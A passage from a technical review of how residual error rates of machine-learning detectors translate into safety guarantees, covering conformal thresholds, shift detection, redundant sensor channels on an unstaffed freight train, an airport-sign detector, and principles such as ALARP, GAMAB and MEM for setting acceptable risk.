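A separate threshold for each subgroup is often a better choice. If the robot has one threshold for daylight and another for darkness, each calibrated to a 1% miss rate, the overall miss rate is 1% for any mix of the two. This requires the robot to recognise which group an image belongs to. Changes within a group can still raise the miss rate, for example if most of the dark test images showed lit streets and the robot later works on unlit ones.

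### False messages in a power grid

Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, tested subgroup thresholds in a simulated rural power grid and found a kind of shift that they do not correct. One learned program forecasts the grid's demand and renewable output, a second estimates voltages, and a third sends instructions to batteries and generators. A verifier checks every number these programs pass on, called a claim, and raises an alarm if the claim appears false. Bahi and Masrur calibrated the verifier on true claims, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed false claims.

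With a single threshold for all claims and a 5% target, the overall false alarm rate was 5.00%, but it ranged from 0.6% to 26.0% across the six types of claim, such as voltages or battery instructions. Using a separate threshold for each type narrowed the range to 4.8–7.7%.

Bahi and Masrur then injected false claims into some time steps and left others clean. On the clean steps, the false alarm rate was 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96% for targets of 1%, 5% and 10%. But for the 5% target, the rate was 16.74% on true claims that shared a step with false ones. The verifier checks whether claims agree with one another and with the physics of the grid, so one wrong voltage can make correct claims about neighbouring points look suspicious. The calibration set came from ordinary operation, and the guarantee failed during incidents, when operators most need it.

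The study also measured the effect of feedback. If the verifier checks the inputs behind an instruction and still rejects it, the verifier computes a safer instruction that keeps all voltages within their limits by an extra margin. Bahi and Masrur wanted this margin to cover the prediction error 95% of the time. They first calculated the margin from accurate voltage estimates, and it covered the error in only 33.2% of the corrected steps in the calibration runs. Corrections happen only after an alarm, when the verifier has often replaced the suspect estimates with less accurate ones of its own.

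They then ran the whole system with alarms and corrections switched on, recorded the errors at the corrected steps and recalculated the margin. The new margin was almost four times as large and covered 95.6% of the corrected steps on test days, but only 84.0% of those when the forecasts or voltage estimates contained injected errors. Both the grid and the false claims were simulated, but the procedure applies to other machines. Developers should calibrate a correction on data from the system as it behaves after an alarm.

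### Updating the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, requires no assumption about how the inputs change. The system keeps adjusting the target it uses in the conformal rule. Applied to misses, the update after the t-th positive is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the required miss rate, errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss reduces αₜ and therefore lowers the alarm threshold. Each detected positive raises it slightly. With α = 1%, one miss cancels 99 detections.

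The long-run rate cannot drift far from the target. If αₜ falls below 0, the system raises an alarm on everything and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the system never raises an alarm, and the next positive brings αₜ down. Adding up the updates shows that after T positives the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With that value and a starting target of 1%, the limit is 199/T, so it takes 19,900 positives to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. With γ = 0.05, it takes only 2,080, but the first miss pushes αₜ so far below zero that the system raises an alarm on every input until 79 more positives have passed.

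In tests on stock-market volatility with a 10% error target, a fixed rule failed badly on the shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule's error rate over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance.

A long-run average is a weak guarantee for a dangerous machine, because months of excessive alarms can offset a cluster of misses in one foggy week. Controlling the average too tightly also has a drawback when the inputs are not shifting. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a constant step size never stops moving the threshold, so the error rate at any given moment never settles. Even a perfectly calibrated system with a 1% miss rate will miss about 100 of 10,000 positives, give or take 10. To hold the count closer to 100, a rule must raise the threshold after a run with few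 misses by chance, which causes extra misses.

Gui and colleagues proved where this cost begins. Suppose the average has to stay within κT^(−β) of the target, where κ is a constant and a larger β means tighter control. When inputs are in fact stable, the momentary deviations from the target then add up to at least the order of

T^max(1/2, β).

For β up to 1/2, this is no worse than for ordinary conformal prediction. The constant-step update corresponds to β = 1, where the total grows in proportion to T. Their alternative uses the ordinary conformal rule and overrides it only when the long-run limit requires it. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reacts to changes more quickly, but keeps the same update and still guarantees only the long-run average.

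All of these methods need true labels after the fact, which is a serious obstacle in physical systems. If a robot fails to detect a person and passes close by without touching them, probably nobody will record the miss. The update then counts only the detections and keeps raising the threshold, which causes more misses. Adaptive updating is therefore safe only where another source, such as a slower and more accurate sensor or a human reviewer, reliably finds the misses.

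### Detecting a shift without labels

Without labels, a system can check whether its inputs or scores differ from earlier ones. Leong's detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two samples in the share of scores below any given value. It raises an alarm when that gap exceeds a threshold set using streams without a shift.

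In each of 800 runs, a text classifier processed 500 harmless prompts, then 300 mostly harmful prompts from a different source. The detector raised an alarm in every run. With the shorter window, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the change. Leong counts only 86.8% of the runs as valid detections, because in the rest the detector raised an alarm before the change or also raised one on a matching stream without a shift. The detector raised false alarms on 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. On a camera that records 30 images a second, even the lowest of these rates would mean a false alarm at least every quarter of an hour.

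These shifts were abrupt and affected every input. In a simulation where only some inputs changed, the detector caught the shift in 80% of runs only when it affected about 20% of inputs. A smaller shift can still be dangerous. In the robot example, the miss rate doubles to 2% when the share of encounters in the dark rises from 5% to 15%. CUSUM, a method that accumulates small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of inputs, but only after about 930 steps.

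Harmless variety in the inputs also triggers these detectors. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with computer code, creative writing and long conversations, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM, run twice on the same kind of mixture, gave false alarms on practically every stream in one run and on 6.6% of streams in the other, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

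A detector that monitors scores can also fail to notice missed obstacles. If a new kind of obstacle scores near zero, as an empty path does, the distribution of scores hardly changes however many obstacles the classifier misses. Monitoring the images themselves can help. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) does this for a traffic-sign classifier in a simulated convoy of vehicles. The monitor, SafeML, measures how far the incoming images differ from the training images in each of the three colour channels. If the p-value for any channel is 0.01 or less, the vehicle stops relying on the sign classifier and switches to a simpler cruise control.

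Testing three channels, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, can produce false alarms on up to 3% of ordinary inputs. An unfamiliar sign with familiar colours may still go undetected, and a change in lighting may trigger the fallback even if the classifier handles it well. The fallback mode therefore has to be safe enough to use often. Developers also need fresh labelled samples from operation to find out whether the miss rate has changed.

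## From errors per image to hazards per hour

Safety targets limit dangerous failures per hour, per flight or per journey, whereas a test usually measures a classifier's misses per image. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how often hazards occur and how the machine combines many images and sensors into one decision:

hazard rate per hour = hazards per hour × probability that the whole system misses a hazard.

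A robot that encounters one person an hour and misses the person entirely in 1% of encounters has a hazard rate of 0.01 per hour, or one miss every hundred hours. A robot usually sees a person in many images and often through several sensors, so its miss rate can be much lower per encounter than per image. The size of the difference depends on whether errors tend to coincide across images and sensors.

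### An airport sign in twelve images

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, examines a detector that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. Aviation guidance classes the loss of such a warning as a minor failure and limits it to 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier study used this limit to derive an allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves the allowance to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

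The detector has little time. It must work from 85 metres away, and an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the detector classifies 12 images. The system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6 of them, so seven misses are enough to lose the warning. If the detector misses each image independently with probability p, the probability of losing the warning is

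Σ C(12, i) p^i (1 − p)^(12−i), with i running from 7 to 12.

For p = 10%, the sum is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted rate. The sum grows roughly with the seventh power of p, so it reaches the permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 12.4%. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing and treats 12.4% as the limit for the true rate.

The number of detections required for confirmation strongly affects how good the detector must be. All the limits below meet the same target, again assuming independent misses.

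| Detections required out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 8.3% |
| 12 | 0.0017% |

A system that needs only one detection can use a very poor detector, but then a single false detection also triggers a warning. Pai leaves false detections to later work, so the choice of six accounts only for missed detections.

### How many images the test needs

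To check the per-image requirement, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and a 0.1% risk of error. This requires 26,393 independent images, a number Pai acknowledges is pessimistic. An exact binomial test with the same margin needs about 6,500 images, provided the detector misses at most 10% of them. If the tester uses the whole gap and only has to show that the true rate is at most 12.4%, about 1,750 are enough.

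As with other video frames, a careful tester would count only about one image per encounter with a sign. Testing the original target directly at the same 99.9% confidence takes 34,536 encounters without a missed sign. Testing single images instead saves only about a quarter of those encounters with Hoeffding's inequality. It saves 95% with the exact test, but that entire saving depends on assuming that the detector's misses within a sequence are independent.

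### Signs that the detector misses every time

The 12 images show the same sign, in the same light, within about a second. Suppose the detector misses 1% of signs in all 12 images, perhaps because they are dirty or have the sun behind them, and misses the other signs in 9.1% of their images. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, so it meets the per-image requirement. But the system loses at least 1% of warnings, 50 times the permitted rate.

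The system also fails to meet the target in less extreme cases. Suppose one sign in a thousand is hard enough that the detector misses it in half of its images. The system then fails to confirm such a sign 39% of the time, and these signs alone produce almost twice the permitted number of lost warnings.

Pai admits that consecutive images are not independent, so engineers cannot use the binomial model to verify the finished system, but argues that the model serves only to set requirements. Pai also keeps the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ as a separate requirement, which a detector that always missed 1% of signs would violate. The 10% figure is therefore a useful design goal, but engineers still have to test the complete system on real image sequences with thousands of separate signs.

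### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) combines detectors instead of successive images in its calculation. Its example is a freight train with no staff on board, travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour. The tolerable hazard rate for missed obstacles is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The proposed detector has three modules, each with two channels. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, with separate cameras and processors. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes if any module reports one. The train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

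Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, because published results suggest that neither technique gets below 2%. They also assume two demands per 24 hours, where a demand is an obstacle or an unusable camera image. If all six channels fail independently, the calculation is as follows.

| Arrangement | Probability of a miss per demand | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
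| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, but 2/24 × 0.0016 is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The mistake does not affect the final figure, which is almost 300 times lower than the tolerable rate. Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors, communication links and voting unit, and found that these hardly changed the result.

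One can also work backwards from the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which at two demands a day allows the whole detector to miss 1.2 demands in a million. Demonstrating this directly with 95% confidence takes 2.5 million obstacles without a miss, or about 3,400 years of operation for one train. If the six channels are independent, each may miss as many as 10% of obstacles. Testers can show this if each channel detects 45 obstacles in a row.

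So the independence assumption replaces 2.5 million obstacles with a few dozen per channel. It does this by assumption alone, and the result is very sensitive to it. Suppose 1% of module failures have a cause common to all three modules, such as an obstacle the same colour as the track bed. The hazard rate is then

2/24 × 0.0016 × 0.01 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is 13 times the tolerable rate and about 4,000 times the rate calculated under independence. To meet the target, no more than about one module failure in 1,300 may be common to all three. Improving the channels hardly helps unless it also removes the common failures.

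Dependence between the two channels inside each module is less damaging, but it can also push the hazard rate above the target. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means independent and 1 means they always fail together, a module misses 2.1% of obstacles instead of 0.16%. Even if the three modules are independent of one another, the hazard rate is then 7.5 × 10⁻⁷.

Any of the six channels can stop the train, so their false alarm rates also add up. If each raises one false alarm every 100 hours, the train brakes unnecessarily about every 17 hours. Gleirscher and colleagues do not calculate how often this would happen.

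### A test for undiscovered types of obstacle

A network may also fail to detect a type of obstacle that nobody thought to include in its training data. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for this based on the coupon collector's problem, which is to calculate how many random coupons a collector must draw to get at least one of each type.

The tester first divides the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without the network's output changing along the way. The tester then draws random obstacle images from a large database until every class has come up at least once, and repeats this many times to learn how many draws it usually takes. With 100 equally common classes, the average is 519 draws, most of which are needed to find the last few classes.

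Next, the tester supposes that one more type exists, which the network misses, and that it makes up a certain share of obstacles. The tester uses that share to calculate how many more draws are needed for the hidden type to appear with high probability. If it does not appear in those draws, the tester concludes that the known classes are complete.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose this as an alternative to counting misses in a random sample, which they say needs too many images. But the tester still has to draw the hidden type for it to appear. If a type makes up 0.1% of obstacles, a 95% chance of drawing it at least once takes 2,995 draws, the same number as an ordinary test without misses. The proposed test shows whether the sample has covered the rare classes that the network already recognises. It cannot reveal a type of obstacle missing from the database, and Gleirscher and colleagues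 do not try the method on an actual network.

A follow-up paper, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), develops the idea into a test that gives an upper confidence limit for the remaining error. The paper again concludes that a detector combining several sensors can meet the tolerable rate.

### Testing for independence

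To justify multiplying the miss rates, Gleirscher and colleagues propose comparing how the two channels reach their decisions. For each test image, an existing algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's output. A chi-squared test, a standard check for association between two variables, is then used to determine whether the two sets of pixels are related. If the sets are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

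This is a weak test of whether the channels fail together. Two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test may find dependence in channels whose errors are unrelated. Conversely, two channels can rely on different pixels and still both fail at dusk. Finding no significant dependence also doesn't prove independence, and a common cause behind just one in a hundred module failures is enough to miss the target.

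Counting joint misses is more direct, but it again requires large samples. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated that showing two detectors have a sufficiently low error correlation takes essentially as much data as testing the combined system directly.

Gleirscher and colleagues consider bad weather as a common cause of failure. They expect the cameras to recognise dense fog, snow or a sandstorm from images without discernible shapes, and to stop the train. That covers a complete loss of vision, but not haze or poor light in which the image still looks normal and the obstacle is hard to see. They also note that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. Their argument for the neural network therefore relies on a newer standard for autonomous systems, ANSI/UL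 4600.

### Programs written separately

Engineers have tested the independence assumption on ordinary software since the 1980s. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Six never failed in a million tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

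However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that independence predicts. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults were often subtle. For instance, several students checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also counts.

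Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They claimed only that using several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran a similar experiment, giving the same specification to AI coding agents. Of the 48 acceptable programs, written in three languages, 27 never failed in a million tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake, and changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent it.

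When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three programs vote, redundancy still cut the average number of failures by a factor of three, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful. But more than half of the 387 comes from a single bad program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs can easily outvote. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the average by a factor of more than a thousand, to about 0.3 per million.

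Ron and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Eckhardt and Lee, which explains that separately developed programs can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The same applies to the train's channels. Suppose 5% of obstacles are hard to see, and each channel misses 80% of these and none of the others. Each channel then has the assumed miss rate of 4%. Even if the channels err independently on each hard obstacle, all six miss it with probability 0.8⁶, or 26%. The detector as a whole misses 1.3% of obstacles, and the hazard rate is 1.1 × 10⁻³ per hour, about 11,000 times the tolerable rate.

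### Networks trained separately

For neural networks, Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation of errors directly. If two networks each have an error rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p), or roughly p² + ρp when p is small.

The first term is the result under independence. When p is small, the second term usually dominates. Even with a correlation of 0.01, adding the second network can reduce the failure probability by at most a factor of 100, however accurate the two networks are.

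They trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on small photographs. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74 when both networks had the same training data, and between 0.57 and 0.66 when they had separate data. Changing a network's structure or its initial weights made almost no difference. On the letters, separate data also made each network less accurate, which cancelled the benefit. By the formula above, both networks are wrong on the same letter about 6.5% of the time, whether or not they share training data. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 1%.

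Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training the networks with an added penalty for making the same mistakes. A mild penalty improved the combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to 72%.

They estimate that developers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a driverless car's vision system is much safer than German drivers. With two independent systems, 52 million would be enough, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise the number to 37 billion. Some special training methods reduced the average correlation to zero or below, but the networks either became less accurate or worked together only slightly better than before.

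These were small networks on simple tasks, but later work on larger models points the same way. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports positive error correlations in all its comparisons of models on the same data, and similar designs tended to make similar errors. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images had an average correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families, so the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were also more correlated, so better models may not be more independent. None of these studies measured obstacle detectors, but they leave little reason to assume that two networks are independent when they receive images of the same scene from the same kind of camera.

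### Different sensors and physical checks

The usual reply is that the channels should work on different physical principles. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Gottschalk and colleagues found some support for this in a toy experiment. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average error correlation was about 0.25, much lower than for networks that saw identical images. But each network was much less accurate than those trained on the letters.

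A second kind of sensor can make up for a common failure of the cameras. In the train example with 1% common failures, suppose a radar detects 95% of the obstacles that all six camera channels miss. The hazard rate falls from 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the target. To meet it, the radar can miss at most 7.5% of those obstacles, whatever its overall miss rate.

Showing this with 95% confidence requires the radar to detect 39 such obstacles without a miss. If the train met obstacles at random, it would encounter about 2.4 million before reaching 39 that all the cameras missed, so this test needs a huge sample, as the direct test does. Staging the conditions in which cameras fail, such as low sun or dark objects at night, avoids the need for such a large sample only if the staged cases resemble the real ones.

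Different sensors can also fail together. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that a driving system combining camera and lidar could usually tolerate a displaced camera. But strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and safety violations became much more frequent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that radar keeps measuring distance when the sun blinds a camera, but this redundancy can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them.

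Another option is to check the classifier against something other than a sensor, such as a map. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, tested this on a network that detects signals in a simulated shunting yard. A "safety shield" is given the signals' positions. If the network misses a signal at one of these positions, the train stops, and the shield discards detections anywhere else. A separate checker rejects any detection it cannot confirm with conventional image processing. The team simulated 500 journeys with each arrangement.

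| Arrangement | Journeys without a dangerous situation | Average distance travelled (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 6 |
| Network and checker | 63.2% | 221 |
| Network and shield | 82.8% | 248 |
| Network, shield and checker | 63.0% | 217 |

The network alone was perfectly safe only because false stop signals halted the train almost at once. The shield let the train travel much further, though 17% of journeys still ended in a dangerous situation. Adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe, because the checker also rejected correct detections. For example, if a signal changed back to stop after the train had detected permission to proceed, the shield no longer intervened, and the train could run past the signal if the checker rejected the new detection.

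A check that can cancel alarms may therefore increase misses even if it removes every false detection, as this checker did. A map also helps only with objects whose positions are known in advance, so it can reveal a missed signal but not a missed person or fallen tree.

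## How much residual error is acceptable, and where

A system that warns pilots about airport signs may be allowed to fail 10,000 times as often per hour as one that detects obstacles in front of a freight train, even if both use equally good detectors. The difference depends partly on how severe the harm would be and on what else could prevent it, such as a pilot who is also looking out of the window. The acceptable error probability per check also depends on how often the system runs the classifier, because small probabilities add up over thousands of checks an hour, and on whether errors occur singly or in runs. False alarms cause problems too, so the system can't simply raise an alarm on everything.

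### Ten checks a second

Phan and colleagues considered the error rates of their NSC networks suitable for "many practical applications", such as performance monitoring. The highest joint miss probability after retraining was 0.15%, on the powertrain model. If a machine ran such a network ten times a second, and the 0.15% also held for the states the machine visited in use, the network would miss a danger in about 54 of its 36,000 checks an hour. The 0.15% comes from only 15 misses in 10,000 test states, so the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.23%, or about 83 misses an hour.

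The harm from missing 54 positive checks an hour depends on how the misses cluster. Suppose 1% of all checks are positive, and the positive checks come in two-second episodes. Each hour then has 18 episodes of 20 checks, and the network misses 15% of those 360 checks.

| Pattern of the 54 missed checks | Result per hour |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ episodes without any alarm |
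| All in a few episodes | 2.7 episodes without any alarm |
| At the start of each episode | 18 alarms, on average 0.3 seconds late |

The first pattern is not credible, because the network always gives the same state the same label and usually gives neighbouring states the same label. The third is plausible for NSC, whose errors mostly lay along the border that a machine crosses as it enters danger. At 90 kilometres per hour, a machine travels 7.5 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds, which matters little if the alarm normally comes several seconds before the accident. If a machine moves along the border for a while, or enters an isolated dangerous region, the misses would be closer to the second pattern. Phan and colleagues tested individual states, so their results do not show how long a run of misses lasts.

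For performance monitoring, even the second pattern may be good enough. A diagnostic tool that records large deviations in the powertrain's air-fuel ratio would catch about 15 of the 18 episodes each hour, and a persistent fault would recur within the hour. But if each episode could end in an accident, missing 2.7 an hour would be 2,700 times the limit for the least severe class of aircraft failure discussed below.

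The retrained powertrain network also raised false alarms on 2.89% of states, or 1,040 times an hour. An engineer can filter these out of a log afterwards, but a vehicle that braked on each of them would be useless. Phan and colleagues' claim is therefore reasonable for the use they name, but does not extend to a function that has to prevent accidents on its own. How often the machine runs the network matters just as much. With two checks a day, for instance one before each departure, the same 0.15% would mean one miss every 11 months.

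### Emergency braking and the car behind

Automatic emergency braking stops a car when the driver fails to react to an imminent collision. If it fails to detect the car ahead, the driver is no worse off than without the system. False braking creates a new danger, because the car behind may not stop in time. Presumably for this reason, the worked example in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers hazards from systems working as designed, sets a limit on false braking but not on missed braking.

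In Betschinske and colleagues' example, the system may brake falsely no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The manufacturer calculates the limit by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If a country's vehicles travel 700 billion kilometres in a year and have 100,000 such collisions, the limit is one false braking in 7 million kilometres. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 21 million kilometres without a false braking.

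Most false brakings do not end in a collision, so the standard allows a manufacturer to relax the limit:

permitted rate of false braking = permitted rate of harm / (P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe)).

The three probabilities are the chance that somebody is exposed to harm, the chance that nobody can then avert it, and the chance that it is serious enough to count. Each is conditional on the one before. If another car is close behind in 10% of false brakings, its driver fails to stop in half of those cases, and every collision counts, the permitted rate is 20 times higher, or one false braking per 350,000 kilometres. The test shortens to about a million kilometres.

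Putze and others, cited by Betschinske and colleagues, warn that these probabilities can depend on the system itself. For example, a detector that mistakes reflections of brake lights for obstacles will cause false braking mostly in dense traffic. If another car is always close behind when this happens, the relaxed limit is ten times too high.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that the benchmark is also too generous, because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision. If it prevents 40% of them but causes as many new ones as the benchmark permits, total collisions rise to 160% of the earlier number. To improve safety, the system has to cause fewer collisions than it prevents. By that measure, a system that fails to prevent 60% of collisions is still worth having if it rarely brakes unnecessarily and drivers do not pay less attention because they rely on it.

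### Pilots, trains and driverless cars

Aviation regulators sort failures by their worst credible effect. Each class has a limit on failures per flight hour and a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the equipment. The last column gives the number of failure-free hours a direct test would need to show with 95% confidence that the limit is met.

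| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level | Direct test, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 |
| Major | much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion |

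*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* classes a failure of its airport-sign detector as minor because pilots still look for the signs themselves, and the warning only helps if they are distracted. The system can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai's assessment excludes that function. If pilots stopped looking and relied on the automatic braking, a missed sign could lead directly to a collision. The failure would then belong to a more severe class, and the same network's error rate might be too high.

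The minor rating therefore depends on the assumption that pilots keep looking. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that operators may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

The freight train has no staff on board, so once the detector has missed a person, only that person can prevent the collision. The train's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour is the same as for a hazardous failure in aviation. But the train can safely stop when in doubt, so its designers can set a low alarm threshold and accept delays. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a false alarm from a system that controls it can be as dangerous as a miss.

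A driverless car has no driver to compensate for a missed object, and if it brakes for no reason, the car behind may hit it. Its designers therefore have to limit both misses and false braking, whereas the designers of an emergency brake can favour a high threshold and those of the train a low one. ISO 21448 has a separate example for collisions caused by late or missed detection, which multiplies the frequency of objects in the car's path by the probability of missing one. If an object appears every 1,000 kilometres and the manufacturer allows one collision in 10 million kilometres, the car may miss at most one object in 10,000. Showing that takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The permitted collision rate in this calculation is invented, and Betschinske and colleagues report no broad agreement even on how much testing is necessary.

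### Four ways to set a limit

ISO 21448 lists four principles from which a manufacturer can derive a limit, and permits others. Three of them come from national safety traditions and also appear in the European railway standard EN 50126. They can lead to very different limits for the same machine.

The earlier example of the unstaffed freight train can be extended by assuming a hazard rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 6,000 hours a year, would then miss an average of 0.6 obstacles a year. If one miss in ten kills somebody, the fleet would cause an average of 0.06 deaths a year.

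British safety law uses ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the operator to keep reducing risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. Suppose a radar halves the number of misses and prevents 0.6 deaths across the fleet over its 20-year life. At €20,000 per train, it would cost €33 million per death prevented, and the operator could probably justify leaving it out. At €500 per train, it would cost about €830,000 per death prevented, and the operator would have to install it even though the train already meets 10⁻⁷.

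French railways use GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. If human drivers overlook one obstacle in a thousand and meet two a day, their hazard rate is 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A detector with a hazard rate 800 times the target would then be acceptable. To apply GAMAB, an operator needs to know how often drivers overlook obstacles, and few railways are likely to have good figures on that.

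Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM), a German principle, limits the risk to each individual. It starts from the death rate of the age group at lowest risk, children between 5 and 15, which is taken to be 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most 5% of that to anyone's risk, or one death per 100,000 people a year. The train fails to detect 1.2 obstacles in a million, so somebody who stands in front of an approaching train once a year is well within the limit. If every missed detection is fatal, a track worker who does so 100 times a year with no other protection has a risk of 1.2 in 10,000, which is 12 times the limit.

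The fourth principle, positive risk balance, requires a technology to prevent more harm than it causes. It is common in debates about automated driving, and a German government ethics commission made it a condition for approval in 2017. For the train, the result depends on which harms the assessor counts. If cheaper trains take freight off the roads, the reduction in deaths from lorry accidents could outweigh the harm from all the missed obstacles. Counting only harm on the railway gives much the same result as GAMAB.

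The only other proposal Betschinske and colleagues know of is "effectively no fleet incidents", by Stellet and others. Taken literally, it would rule out this fleet, which would miss about 18 obstacles in 30 years.

For the same train, GAMAB would permit a hazard rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, while MEM, applied to the unprotected track worker, would permit 8.3 × 10⁻⁹. The choice of principle changes the requirement by a factor of 10,000, a larger change than any training or threshold-setting method in this field has made to an error rate. A safety case should therefore state which principle it uses and why.

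### Who bears the risk

Except for MEM, these principles mostly deal with totals, and a total can look acceptable while a few people bear most of the risk. Suppose 1% of the people at level crossings use wheelchairs, and a detector misses 5% of them but only 0.05% of everyone else. The detector misses about 0.1% of people overall, but wheelchair users account for about half of those misses, and each of them is 100 times as likely to go undetected as another person.

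Defenders of average error rates can reply that every safety measure helps some people more than others. If human drivers miss 10% of wheelchair users, the detector halves their risk, and rejecting it for being unequal would leave them worse off. This is a fair argument, but it requires measuring the miss rate for wheelchair users separately. A random sample would need about 300,000 encounters to include enough wheelchair users to certify a limit of 0.1% on that rate.

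Unequal risk is harder to defend when the people who bear it gain nothing from the system. Somebody at a level crossing takes on risk from a railway without sharing in the cheaper freight its customers get. People living beside the line also can't avoid the risk by choosing another way to travel, as a passenger can.

### How people judge a missed person

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, tested how people rate different kinds of miss. In each of three laboratory experiments, 33 participants watched sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Red highlights, which Müller had placed by hand, marked the people that an AI system had supposedly detected. The participants rated the system from 0 to 100. Müller told them that its only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

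| Experiment | What the system did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | detected everyone | 95.0 |
| 1 | missed people who were hard to see | 66.2 |
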